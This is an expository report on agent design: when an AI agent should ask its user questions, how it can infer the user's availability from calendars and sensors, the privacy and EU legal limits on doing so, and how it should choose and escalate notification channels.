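An answer that arrives late in a task can still help an agent. In Gulati and colleagues' experiments on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned it, and late answers about goals and inputs helped too. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. The evidence of harm on MCP-Atlas is also very thin. Agents there scored 0.39 with a late answer about goals and 0.40 without one. For inputs learned at 90%, the scores were 0.25 and 0.33, a difference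 of about two pairs out of 28.

Late answers may look better on SWE-Bench Pro than they were, because some of the "90%" answers weren't late. Tasks took between 1 and 121 actions, and when a model normally needed only one, all five messages arrived after the first action. The paper's results include those runs.

The other results add little. On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, so an effect of timing would be hard to detect. On MCP-Atlas, agents with a missing constraint did as well as those with full instructions, so there was nothing for an answer to improve. Only 5 pairs on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro tested missing context.

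Wasted work is a more consistent reason to ask early. On TheAgentCompany, none of the actions before the answer were wasted when it came at the 10% mark, compared with 21.7% when it came at the 90% mark. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures count an action as wasted if it was missing from the run with full instructions, so they include some useful exploration.

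In a different experiment, agents benefited greatly from late information. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 165 web tasks, with and without a message partway through that gave a necessary change or detail. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13.9% of the tasks without the message, 47.3% when it came 20% of the way through, and 57.0% when it came 80% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with the later message (42.4%) than with the earlier one (47.3%), but far better than without one (13.3%).

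Many of these tasks involved looking things up, so the agent often had little to undo when it changed course. It still had to notice which earlier steps the user's message affected. In one failed run, the user gave a new starting point for a route. The agent acknowledged it but left the old starting point in the map's search box and reported the wrong travel times.

Together, these experiments support asking about the goal before starting any work that depends on it, but they don't support withholding a question because it is late. If the agent discovers 80% of the way through that it has misunderstood the task, it should usually still ask, especially if somebody can revise the work.

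The 10% figure may not apply to longer tasks. MCP-Atlas tasks normally took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% usually meant after the first action. In an eight-hour task, 10% is 48 minutes, and an agent could do a lot of damage in that time or none. The amount of work that depends on the guess matters more than the percentage. If the user will be free in twenty minutes, the agent can spend that time on steps that don't depend on the answer.

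### When the agent may fix the problem itself

Asking early sometimes wastes the user's time, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs and found 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of these without outside help.

In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and returned to the airline's site three steps later. An agent that called its user as soon as it had typed in the wrong place would have interrupted them unnecessarily.

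Agents corrected 54.8% of errors in a set of computer tasks covering browsers and desktop programs, and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. The median correction took two steps in the computer tasks and three in the web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. In the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%.

These figures give a rough idea of how long to wait. If agents correct 54.8% of errors, and half of those corrections take two steps or fewer, then waiting two steps avoids at least 27 questions per 100 errors. If each message costs $10, this saves an average of $2.74 per error, so waiting is worthwhile if each step of delay costs less than $1.37. For the web tasks, waiting three steps is worthwhile only if each step costs less than about 55 cents.

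Estimating how long a decision can wait assumes that somebody has noticed the error. An agent won't ask for help with a mistake it hasn't noticed, and if it has noticed, it is probably about to correct the mistake itself. The decision to wait or intervene may therefore fall to a separate monitoring program. Duan and colleagues built one that uses the agent's last five steps to predict whether it will recover. Depending on the model, the program identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would not correct. About three in ten of its warnings were about errors that the agent did correct.

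The study included no interventions during runs, so it could not measure whether well-timed help would have led to more completed tasks. Agents that corrected all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks. Those that corrected only some completed 18.0%, about the same as the 20.6% for those that corrected none. Part of the gap may exist because errors are easier to correct in easier tasks. Even so, a few successful corrections are a poor reason to assume that an agent will complete the task.

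Waiting makes the most sense for mistakes the agent can see, such as text entered in the wrong field on a web page. If the agent picks the wrong supplier because it doesn't know the user prefers supplier B, taking more steps won't reveal that preference and will add work that depends on the wrong supplier. Waiting also doesn't help once the agent has sent a mistaken email to a customer.

### Misjudged and invented urgency

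Messages can be urgent without sounding urgent. A driver who asks "Are you still fine with the new address?" may be about to leave. An agent that judged urgency only by wording would rank that question below an advertisement with the subject line "LAST CHANCE".

Advertisers and fraudsters use urgent language because it works. Horvitz and colleagues had their program treat phrases such as "Limited offer" as signs of junk mail, not of a deadline. *RADAMS* (2021), a paper on attacks that overload security staff with alerts, models an operator who may abandon one inspection when a new alert has a more time-sensitive label. An attacker who can influence those labels can draw the operator away from the real attack.

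An agent should check a claimed deadline against something the sender doesn't control, such as a signed contract or the firm's own order history. It should also work out what missing the deadline would cost. Suppose someone emails, claiming to be a supplier that has changed banks and needs $8,000 by 15:00. If the email is real, paying late will cost $200. If it is a fraud, paying will lose the $8,000. Waiting to check is cheaper on average if the chance of fraud is above about 2.4%, as it surely is when bank details change unexpectedly.

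Even a real deadline is no substitute for required approval. Otherwise anyone could get around the approval rule by writing "urgent" in an email.

Time pressure can also make a model's decisions worse. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) told models to answer faster while they were working on mathematics and programming problems. On the harder problems, some models abandoned their reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer. They call this behavior panic, and it accounted for more than 90% of the new errors. The main tests used fairly small models without tools, so agents may react differently. Still, designers have some reason to tell an agent that it has 14 minutes left rather than to hurry.

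## Inferring availability from calendars and activity

An agent that holds a question until 12:30 assumes that its user will be free then. It has to judge this from indirect evidence, such as a calendar entry, a locked phone or a burst of typing. Even a prompt reply doesn't show how much the question disrupted the user. Someone halfway through checking a contract may lose their place but still answer within a minute, just as quickly as someone on a train who wasn't disrupted at all.

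### What each signal shows and gives away

| Signal | What it shows | How it misleads | What collecting it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries | Where the user planned to be, and with whom | People skip meetings, and forget to enter others | Medical appointments, job interviews |
| Presence status | Whether a chat program has detected activity, or what the user chose to display | "Away" may mean reading on paper; "busy" may be left over from yesterday | Working hours and breaks |
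| Typing and application use | Whether the user is at the computer, and how often they switch tasks | Steady typing could be a report or a chat about lunch | File names, websites, pace of work |
| Phone state | Whether the phone is locked, silenced or just used | An idle phone may be beside its owner or in another room | Sleep, calls, daily habits |
| Location | Whether the user is at the office, at home or traveling | People both work and meet friends in the same café | Home address, clinics, places of worship |
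| Sound | Whether anyone nearby is talking | A silent person may be concentrating | Conversations of people who never agreed to it |
| Reply history | How fast the user answered at similar times | People sometimes answer fast because they feel they must | Whom the user answers first, and whom they ignore |

*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Anderson, Hübener and colleagues, 2018) lists these signals and others that need special equipment, including pupil size, heart rate and brain waves. Measuring pupil size takes an eye tracker, which few people would wear just to help an agent time its questions.

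Reply history records what the user did, but a quick reply doesn't necessarily mean the user was available. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017) reviews studies in which people answered personal messages quickly because of social pressure, and responded to notifications faster when they were stressed. An agent that learned only from reply times might therefore interrupt when the user is most stressed. Reply history also covers only the times when somebody asked the user something. If the agent never asks anything before 10 a.m., it won't learn that the user is happy to answer questions over breakfast.

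Researchers usually combine several signals. The 1999 alert program from Horvitz and colleagues estimated its user's state of attention from the calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office and the software in use.

### Will the user go to the meeting?

A calendar shows what someone planned to do, which is often different from what they do. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, in *Coordinate* (2002), describe a Microsoft prototype that treated each appointment as uncertain. It estimated the probability that the user would attend and, separately, how disruptive an interruption would be if they did. The user had assigned a dollar cost to each level of disruption, and a default cost to free time. The program combined them as follows:

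expected cost of interruption = probability of attending × average cost in the meeting + probability of not attending × default cost

Suppose an agent has a question at 14:00, when the user's calendar shows a budget review. The user is 70% likely to attend. During the meeting, an interruption would cost $5, $20 or $60, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the user skips the meeting, it would cost $5. These numbers are invented.

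average cost in the meeting = (0.2 × $5) + (0.5 × $20) + (0.3 × $60) = $29

expected cost of interruption = (0.7 × $29) + (0.3 × $5) = $21.80

If asking now would save $15 compared with asking later, the agent should wait unless the chance that the user is in the meeting falls below about 42%. Suppose that at 14:10 the agent detects typing on the user's office computer, which lowers the chance to 10%. The expected cost of interrupting falls to $7.40, which is less than the $15 saving, so the agent should send the question.

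Coordinate learned to predict whether a user would attend a meeting from features such as its length, whether it recurred, how many people were invited, whether the user had accepted, and whether the invitation came from a person or through a mailing list. For its training examples, it labeled a meeting as missed if the user had been using their desktop computer through much of it, and the user could then correct the labels. This rule was reasonable in 2002, but today it would label almost every video call as missed.

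Horvitz and colleagues tested the model on one person's calendar, using 559 appointments for training and the next 100 for testing. It correctly predicted attendance for 92% of the test appointments and the level of interruptibility for 81%. The user had attended 64% of all the appointments and rated half of them as hard to interrupt, so always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 64% of the time for attendance and 50% for interruptibility. The improvement is large, and testing on later appointments is a fair imitation of real use. However, the results come from one person, and only the research team had used the system.

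The formula covers disruption but not whether the user will see the question. Coordinate made separate forecasts for that, such as when someone who had left their office would return or when they would next read email. It also weighted these forecasts by how likely the user was to attend a meeting. If the user has a 10% chance of being back at their desk by 14:30 when they attend the review, and an 80% chance when they don't, the overall chance is (0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 80%) = 31%.

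### Sensors against human judges

Someone who looks through an open office door can usually tell whether to come back later. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues measured how well people make this judgment and tested whether software could match them. They recorded 602 hours with a camera and microphone in the offices of four senior university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted the administrators to rate how interruptible they were from 1 to 5. The administrators chose the least interruptible rating 32% of the time.

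Forty paid observers then watched the 15 or 30 seconds before a rating and guessed the rating. They correctly judged whether a moment was rated least interruptible 76.9% of the time, compared with 70.6% for someone who never picked that rating. In half of all cases, the observers thought the administrators were more interruptible than the administrators had said, and in only 19% did they think them less interruptible. Confident observers did no better than the rest.

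The best statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "not the worst". Its sensors were simulated by people who watched the recordings and noted when someone typed, stood up or picked up the phone. A model that used only one signal, whether anybody in the room was talking, was still right 75.9% of the time. Fogarty and colleagues replaced the human notes on talking with software that analyzed the rather noisy audio, and added the time, phone, keyboard and mouse as inputs. The resulting model was as accurate as the observers.

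The result for talking partly reflects how the researchers scored unanswered prompts. The administrators didn't answer 54 prompts, mostly because they were on the phone or with a visitor, and the researchers counted all 54 as least interruptible, which made up a quarter of that category. The 82.4% may also be inflated, because the method chose ten features out of nearly 500 to suit that model. With features chosen independently of the model, the software only matched the observers. The administrators also kept their doors open 98.6% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about people who close the door to think.

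A sensor that detects talking can't distinguish a programmer tracing a difficult fault from one reading the news. In *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty, Ko and colleagues note that earlier work mostly reported on social engagement, and they study task engagement separately. Computer activity may help detect it. According to Microsoft's summary of Fogarty's talk *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, a typical laptop with no added sensors can support models that identify the worst moments to interrupt better than human observers do.

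A detector's accuracy doesn't show how much disruption it would prevent. Suppose a user is busy 32% of the time, and a message costs $20 when they are busy and $2 when they are free. An agent that ignores timing imposes an average cost of $7.76 per message. A detector that always reports "free" would be right 68% of the time but wouldn't reduce that cost. A detector that recognizes 70% of busy moments and wrongly flags 10% of free ones would be right about 84% of the time. If the agent sent messages only when this second detector reported "free", the average cost would fall to about $4.44.

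### Training a model with a busy button

In *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004), users trained their own models. A pop-up appeared at random moments, and the user clicked "Busy" or "Not Busy". The program recorded their computer activity, meetings, location and whether they were talking, and learned which patterns went with which answer. For one program manager, the most informative clue was the number of different windows visited in the previous five minutes.

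After several weeks, the models were right 87%, 85%, 71% and 70% of the time for the four people in the study. The two people with the most accurate models also contributed the most examples, 2,365 and 1,449, compared with 789 and 470 for the others. Horvitz and colleagues don't say how often each person was busy, so it is unclear how much better 70% is than guessing. They also drew the test examples at random from the same weeks as the training examples, which probably raised the scores, because a test example could come from the same busy hour as a training example.

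The participants found the pop-ups somewhat annoying, a drawback in a program meant to reduce interruptions. A later extension of BusyBody weighed the expected value of each pop-up against the disruption it would cause before showing it. An agent that asks three questions a day would still take more than two years to ask 2,365, so training a detailed model this way makes sense only if many programs can share it.

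### Finding a gap in someone's work

A program can also look for breakpoints, moments when an interruption disrupts less, without estimating how busy the user is. In a 2007 study that Mehrotra and Musolesi describe, Iqbal and Bailey had observers watch screen recordings of people at work and mark large, medium and small breakpoints. The researchers then trained models to find the same points from events such as closing an application or switching to another document. Of the points the models flagged, 69% to 87% were real, depending on the size of the breakpoint.

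That figure leaves out the breakpoints the models missed. When an agent's question can wait, a false breakpoint is worse than a missed one, because the agent could interrupt the person mid-sentence, whereas after a miss it can use the next breakpoint. Such an agent should therefore set the detector to flag only the clearest breakpoints. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) went on to automate notification scheduling, which earlier experimenters had done by hand.

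Waiting a few minutes may achieve much of the same benefit. Another Microsoft study covered by the survey examined 113 people over two days and found that they typically went from busy to free in about two minutes. The researchers proposed holding an alert until the user is free or a time limit is reached, and set the limit at three minutes for email of medium urgency and four for email of low urgency. But two minutes is an average over many short busy spells, and so short a wait won't help an agent whose user has just started a two-hour workshop.

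Other systems have shown the estimate to colleagues. FlowLight is a lamp on a worker's desk that changes color like a traffic light, depending on how much they use the keyboard and mouse compared with their past activity. It also updates their Skype status, which mutes notifications when they are concentrating. *The Cost of Interruptions at Work* describes a trial with 449 people at 15 sites of a multinational company, in which the lamps reduced interruptions by 46%.

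Some of that improvement may have had little to do with the sensing. Employees said that the lamps made people more respectful of each other's time, and even a lamp based on a crude estimate might remind a colleague to think before knocking. Lilsys, an earlier system with sound, motion, phone and door sensors, ran in an office for about seven months. Its users reported that interruptions were better but not much less frequent.

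FlowLight also limits how long the lamp can be red each day, so that nobody feels guilty for not working hard enough or competes to look busiest. As a result, the lamp may turn green while its owner is still concentrating, and an agent that treated the matching Skype status as a measure of concentration would sometimes be wrong.

### What a phone can predict

Phones go where their owners go, so researchers have been able to test predictions outside the office. Mehrotra and Musolesi report these results:

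| What the model predicted | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user was available for a call | 418 people, over 31,000 calls | 83.2% correct |
| Whether the user was attentive to the phone | 42 people, two weeks | 80% correct |
| Whether the user would attend to a message | 24 people, two weeks | 70.6% correct |
| Whether it was a good moment to interrupt | 20 people, two weeks | 60% correct |
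| Whether the user would accept a notification | 35 people, about 70,000 notifications | Recognized 70% of those accepted and 80% of those not |

These models predicted different things. Some researchers asked people how they felt about an interruption, while others treated any response within ten minutes as a sign of a good moment to interrupt. It is easier to predict whether someone will respond than whether they will be glad of the interruption, which may explain why the 60% result is the lowest.

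Five facts were nearly enough to predict whether a user was available for a call: when the user last changed the ringer setting, locked or unlocked the screen, plugged in or unplugged the phone, and had a call, and whether the screen was currently locked. With only these, the model was right 79.6% of the time. A phone could collect them without recording location or sound.

Breakpoints seem to help on phones too. A system called Attelia held notifications until a natural break in phone use. In a daily-life trial with 30 people, it reduced their reported mental load by 33%. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* found that people dealt with notifications faster just after finishing a call or text message than at random times. They already had the phone in their hands, so the speed doesn't prove that they minded the interruption less.

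A message's content may matter more than its timing. In one experiment, 11 people received interesting and uninteresting notifications at times they had said were convenient or inconvenient. They were much more receptive to the interesting ones, but the timing made no significant difference. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of timing, but the result suggests that an agent can't make an uninteresting message welcome by waiting for a convenient time.

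### Timing help from an AI assistant

In 2025, Kevin Pu and colleagues tested the timing of help from ProMemAssist, an assistant built on language models that runs on smart glasses. It uses what its wearer sees and hears to estimate what they are holding in mind, and offers help only when that seems worth the disruption. During demanding tasks, twelve people used both ProMemAssist and a version in which a language model decided when to help without such an estimate. ProMemAssist offered help more selectively, and people engaged more with what it offered.

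Pu and another team also had 18 programmers try three versions of an AI assistant. One waited for a request, and the other two offered help based on activity in the code editor. The programmers worked more efficiently with the versions that offered help, but these also disrupted their work. Showing where the assistant was and what it was doing reduced the disruption. A designer might therefore get some of the benefit of good timing by making the agent visible, so that its user can anticipate its questions.

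In 2026, Nadine Kuo and colleagues published a five-day field study of 15 professional developers working in their usual software. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions an assistant made after they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, for example just after they had declined an edit. This agrees with older research on breakpoints, and the software could detect the breakpoints without a camera or microphone. But the developers could ignore a suggestion without consequence, which isn't always true of an agent's question.

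A language model can also read a screen or a calendar and interpret details that older programs missed, such as an entry called "Mum, hospital". In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues built a system that reads screenshots and writes statements about the user, for example that they are preparing for a friend's wedding, each with a confidence level. The researchers checked whether the statements were accurate and whether the help based on them was useful. But a correct statement about what someone is doing doesn't show whether they would mind a question, so a designer would still need to compare the model's guesses with users' own ratings, as Fogarty's team did.

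Researchers are still moving older approaches from the laboratory into practice. *From Lab to Field* (Maleck and Gross, 2026) presents work on bringing interruption management based on mental load into real workplaces.

### One model for each person

People differ too much for one model to suit everybody. One of Fogarty's four administrators gave the most interruptible rating 31.5% of the time and another only 6.6%, although they had similar jobs. Their days may have differed, or they may have interpreted the rating differently, but an agent has to respect the user's own interpretation. Mehrotra and Musolesi mention a survey in which some people didn't mind interruptions at work and others found them very disruptive. In the study of phone calls, training a separate model for each person also improved the predictions.

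A new agent has no examples from its user. BusyBody's designers dealt with this by starting with a model trained on other people and gradually giving more weight to the personal one. For instance, suppose the general model estimates a 40% chance that the user is busy, and the personal model estimates 80%. With 30 personal examples, the program might give the personal model a quarter of the weight:

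(0.75 × 40%) + (0.25 × 80%) = 50%

With 270 examples, it might reverse the weights, which would raise the estimate to 70%. These weights are invented, and a developer would set real ones by checking how well each model predicts new examples.

To estimate when someone would return to their desk, Microsoft's earlier presence forecasting program looked for past absences that matched the current day, time and meeting status. If it found too few, it relaxed the conditions, perhaps from Tuesday afternoons to all weekday afternoons. The researchers found that several weeks of records were enough for useful forecasts. One of the phone systems in the survey began to make stable predictions within a week.

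On an agent's first day, it is simpler to ask the user when they are available. A question like "You have meetings until three. Is half past three a good time for questions?" takes the user five seconds to answer, and the agent then doesn't have to infer their availability that afternoon.

### When to take the user's word for it

Users can state their availability by setting quiet hours or a busy status. These settings are a better guide than inference from calendars and activity when the data doesn't show the reason a person is unavailable. For example, someone who has just had bad news may type, walk and answer the phone as usual. Settings are also better when a wrong guess would be serious, such as one that leads to a call during a funeral, and when the agent has too little history to infer availability reliably.

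But people don't keep such settings up to date. Fogarty and colleagues note that people who switch off notifications for a meeting forget to switch them back on, and that switching everything off also blocks messages they need. BusyBody's users could silence its pop-ups for an hour or a day, after which the pop-ups resumed. A busy status that also expired by itself would help when people forget to clear it.

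Users may not describe their own habits accurately either. In the study of 70,000 notifications, the model was better than people's own rules at predicting which notifications they would accept. That doesn't entitle an agent to override those rules. Someone may forbid messages after 20:00 precisely because they know they would answer them.

A designer can treat the limits a user sets explicitly as fixed and infer availability only within them. The agent can also propose a rule and let the user decide. PrefMiner, an Android system described by Mehrotra and Musolesi, learned from which notifications people dismissed and suggested 179 filtering rules, of which users accepted 57%. The refusals are a good argument for asking first, because applying every rule silently would have hidden notifications that people wanted.

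### Sharing the answer without the reasons

An agent needs very little information to time a question. "Wait until 15:30" is enough, even if a program had to examine a calendar, microphone audio and a list of open windows to work that out. How much private information leaves the user's computer therefore depends largely on where that program runs.

BusyBody could run entirely on the user's computer or send its records to a server. Using a server let it combine activity from several machines, but also put the user's window titles, including file names and web addresses, in one place. For an agent that runs in the cloud, a small program on the user's device could receive a request such as "I have a two-minute question" and return only a time. The program could also delete the raw records after updating its model.

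Coordinate was meant to tell authorized colleagues the expected cost of an interruption at a given time. Bestcom, a related Microsoft system, shared even less information. When someone tried to reach a colleague, it could connect them, move the conversation to another channel, take a message or offer a better time, usually without giving the reason.

Sharing only a user's cost of interruption can still reveal private information. If the cost jumps to $60 every Tuesday at 16:00, a colleague who checks it weekly can guess that the user has a standing appointment, and perhaps what kind. Replacing the dollar amount with "now" or "later", and limiting who can ask, makes such guesses harder. These measures don't hide anything from an agent that can already read the whole calendar, so they mainly protect the user from colleagues, the employer and other people's agents.

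Sensors also pick up bystanders. The administrators in Fogarty's study could stop the recording for half an hour by pressing the space bar and could have recordings destroyed afterwards. Signs warned their visitors about the recording. A home worker's family would need at least as much protection from a microphone that detects talking, even if it stores only whether anyone talked in each minute.

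### Monitoring at work under EU law

A record of when each person was typing, talking or away from their desk could help an agent decide when to interrupt, but a manager could also use it to rank staff by hours of activity. In the European Union, such records are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting them, must tell staff the purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Systematic monitoring usually also requires a formal assessment of the risks to staff.

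Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission counts how someone types as biometric data, but not what they write. It also says that general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify for the exception.

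A program that infers from a calendar that someone is in a meeting is well outside the ban. The ban probably does cover a program that detects frustration in an employee's typing rhythm, even if it does so only to hold a question until they calm down. Estimates of mental workload are harder to classify. The Act doesn't count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, but concentrating on a difficult task isn't clearly a physical state or an emotion.

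The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behavior as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. An employer who used an agent's availability estimates to judge how hard people work could make the system high-risk, even though its designers only wanted the agent to know when to ask a question.

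## Choosing between a quiet note, a message and a call

Once an agent has decided to contact its user, it still has to choose how. In the flight example, a message followed by a call was the best plan because the fare was about to expire. An agent with a day to spare could have put the same question in an evening summary.

### What each channel can do

Channels differ in how likely the user is to notice them in time, how much they disrupt, how much they can convey, and how sure the agent can be about who is replying. The table compares five channels, using rough judgments based on how each one works rather than measurements. A focus mode is a phone setting that silences most notifications.

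| Channel | Chance that the user notices in time | Interruption cost | What it can convey | Who might reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Low, unless the user goes looking | Almost none | Every detail | Nobody, since it needs no reply |
| Daily digest at 17:00 | High for tomorrow's decisions, none for this afternoon's | Low, and shared among many items | Several decisions, with background | Anyone with access to the user's account |
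| Chat message | Good within an hour or two during work | Moderate | Text, documents, buttons | Anyone at the user's unlocked computer |
| Push notification that breaks through a focus mode | Good within minutes, if the phone is nearby | High | A line or two, with a link to the rest | Anyone who can unlock the phone |
| Phone call | Immediate, if the user picks up | Usually the highest | A few spoken facts | Anyone who picks up |

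A message can sometimes disrupt a person more than a call. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) cites a 1992 experiment by Storch in which on-screen messages disrupted people entering data more than phone calls or visitors did. This may be because the messages appeared on the screen where people were working. A call would probably be more disruptive for someone in a meeting.

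A channel can also become less effective with use. Anderson and colleagues put the average at about 100 phone notifications a day, many of them irrelevant, and note that some people respond by turning them all off. If an agent sends every progress update as a push notification, its user may miss the one that requires a decision.

### Who controls the timing

A designer also has to decide who controls the moment when the interruption begins. McFarlane distinguished four methods:

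- Immediate: the software interrupts at once, and the person has to deal with it. A phone call comes close to this, although the user can decline it.
- Negotiated: the software announces that it needs attention, and the person chooses when to give it. Most chat messages work this way.
- Mediated: something in between, such as a program that estimates how busy the person is, decides when to let the interruption through.
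- Scheduled: interruptions arrive at fixed times, as in a daily digest.

To compare them, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which diplomats jumped from an embassy. The player moved a pair of stretcher-bearers and had to bounce each diplomat three times to get them to safety. Each four-and-a-half-minute round had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions. Each interruption was a small puzzle about matching colored shapes, and it covered the game while the diplomats kept falling.

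Every player tried all four methods. The immediate method showed puzzles as soon as they were due. The negotiated method flashed a blank puzzle for 0.15 seconds, and the player pressed a key when ready to solve it. The mediated method held puzzles back while several diplomats were in the air, and the scheduled method released them every 25 seconds.

| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
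| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Solving puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Leaving few puzzles unsolved | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Solving puzzles correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Switching rarely between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the player | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane gives one player's scores as an example. Over two rounds with 118 jumpers, this person saved 80 without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

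McFarlane recommends negotiated interruptions, or immediate ones when small delays matter. For an agent, that suggests sending a message by default and calling only when a delay of a few minutes would matter.

The experiment is a poor guide to digests, though. The scheduled version delivered about seven puzzles at a time while diplomats fell unseen, which probably explains much of its low score. A user who reads a digest at the end of the day has no such urgent task to neglect. The players also faced an interruption every three or four seconds, far more often than any sensible agent would interrupt. The mediated version followed one crude rule, so its results are weak evidence about a program that estimates availability well.

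Seventeen players liked the negotiated method best, but nine ranked it third or last. Players tended to save the most diplomats with the method they preferred, so designers have reason to let users choose their method.

### Notification levels on phones

Phone makers already let apps signal how much attention a notification deserves. Apple introduced four levels for the iPhone in 2021:

1. Passive notifications join the list without a sound and without lighting up the screen.
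2. Active notifications light up the screen and can make a sound, but a focus mode can hold them back.
3. Time-sensitive notifications can break through a focus mode if the user allows it.
4. Critical alerts sound even when the phone is muted. An app needs Apple's permission to send them, and they are meant for matters such as health and public safety.

An agent could send progress updates as passive notifications and a question that needs an answer later today as an active one. It could mark an approval request as time-sensitive if the chance to act will be gone within the hour. Very few agents will have a good reason to send a critical alert.

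Since 2017, Android has required developers to sort an app's notifications into categories, and users can set the importance of each category. A user can therefore silence an agent's progress updates without silencing its approval requests, if the developer put them in separate categories.

Because agents can misjudge urgency, a developer could allow time-sensitive notifications only for requests with a deadline that the software has checked.

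### When to try a louder channel

Companies that run websites have long had to decide when a program should wake somebody up. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, divides the output of monitoring software into alerts, tickets and logs. An alert means a person must act immediately, and a ticket means someone must act, but not immediately. Nobody has to read the logs unless they are investigating a problem.

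The book gives typical response times of five minutes for the most urgent services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Teams usually have a second engineer on duty in case the first doesn't respond. The book recommends at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours, including the follow-up.

These rules come from experience, not controlled trials, and an engineer on duty, unlike an agent's user, is paid to keep a phone nearby. Paging software lets an engineer acknowledge an alert before solving the problem, which stops the software from contacting anyone else. Agents could still copy this feature by letting a user tap "I'll answer in ten minutes", which would avoid a pointless call.

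Microsoft's Priorities, an email program that Horvitz and colleagues describe, forwarded urgent messages to a user's phone. Early versions waited until a message had gone unread for a set time, such as 30 minutes, with no sign of the user at the computer. A later version could forward the message at once if the user was likely to be away for long, for example with a probability of at least 85%. A fixed wait gives a user who is about to return time to see the message at the computer, but it needlessly delays the message if the user has just left for the airport.

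An agent can escalate as follows:

1. It works out when it needs the answer, which is the deadline minus the time it will take to act.
2. It starts with the cheapest channel that is likely to bring an answer by then.
3. It sets a time limit for the reply.
4. If the limit passes, it moves to a more intrusive channel or contacts another person.
5. When somebody answers, it withdraws the request everywhere else.

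The latest moment to call is therefore:

latest moment to call = deadline − time to get an answer by phone − time to act on the answer

Suppose an agent is preparing a bid that its user has authorized it to submit by 17:00, and it doesn't know whether to include a longer warranty. Once it has the answer, it needs 25 minutes to recalculate the price and upload the documents. It also allows ten minutes for the phone call, including a second attempt and time for the user to think, so it must call by 16:25.

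If the agent also wants time to try a colleague, it has to call the user ten minutes earlier:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | Send a chat message, and work on other parts of the bid |
| 15:45 | Send a time-sensitive notification |
| 16:15 | Call the user |
| 16:25 | Call the colleague |
| 16:35 | Last moment for an answer |
| 17:00 | The bid is due |

The agent should estimate these durations cautiously. If 25 minutes is only the average time for the final steps, the agent could easily miss the deadline even if it gets the answer at 16:35. It would do better to allow the time in which, say, 95% of similar uploads finish.

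The colleague also needs the authority to decide, and the user may not want them to see the question. The user can settle both points by naming a deputy in advance.

When waiting does no harm before the deadline, the agent should put off the call until the latest safe moment, because a reply may make it unnecessary. When the loss grows steadily, it should compare one more minute of waiting with calling now. Suppose a call would cost the user $40, and there is a 2% chance that they will answer the message in the next minute. Waiting that minute saves an average of 0.02 × $40 = $0.80. If a minute's delay costs more than 80 cents, the agent should call. As the silence continues, the chance of a reply in any given minute usually falls, so calling becomes the better choice even if the loss per minute stays the same. (This assumes that the user will answer the call.)

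### Why a message gets no reply

A louder channel helps in only some of the cases where a person doesn't respond. In McFarlane and Latorella's scheme, as summarized by Mehrotra and Musolesi, people may fail to act on an interruption because they didn't notice it, didn't understand what they were being asked to do, or decided not to deal with it.

Suppose a user has a 90% chance of noticing a message, an 80% chance of understanding it if they notice it, and a 70% chance of answering in time if they understand it. The chance of a useful reply is then:

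0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about 50%.

This would rise to 56% if the user were certain to notice the notification, and to 63% if they were certain to understand its wording. With these invented numbers, the agent would gain more by rewriting the question than by making the notification more noticeable.

A call will only annoy someone who has read the question and decided to leave it until after lunch. If the chat program shows that the user has read the message, the agent should be slower to escalate, unless there is a deadline the user may not know about.

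### What agent products offer in late 2026

Remote Control lets Claude Code users connect their phones to an agent running on their own computer. Anthropic provides two switches for push notifications. One covers permission requests and questions, and the other lets Claude send notifications when it decides something is worth reporting. A user can also ask in the instructions to be notified when, for example, a set of tests finishes. There are no finer settings, so users can't allow notifications about deletions while muting those about file edits.

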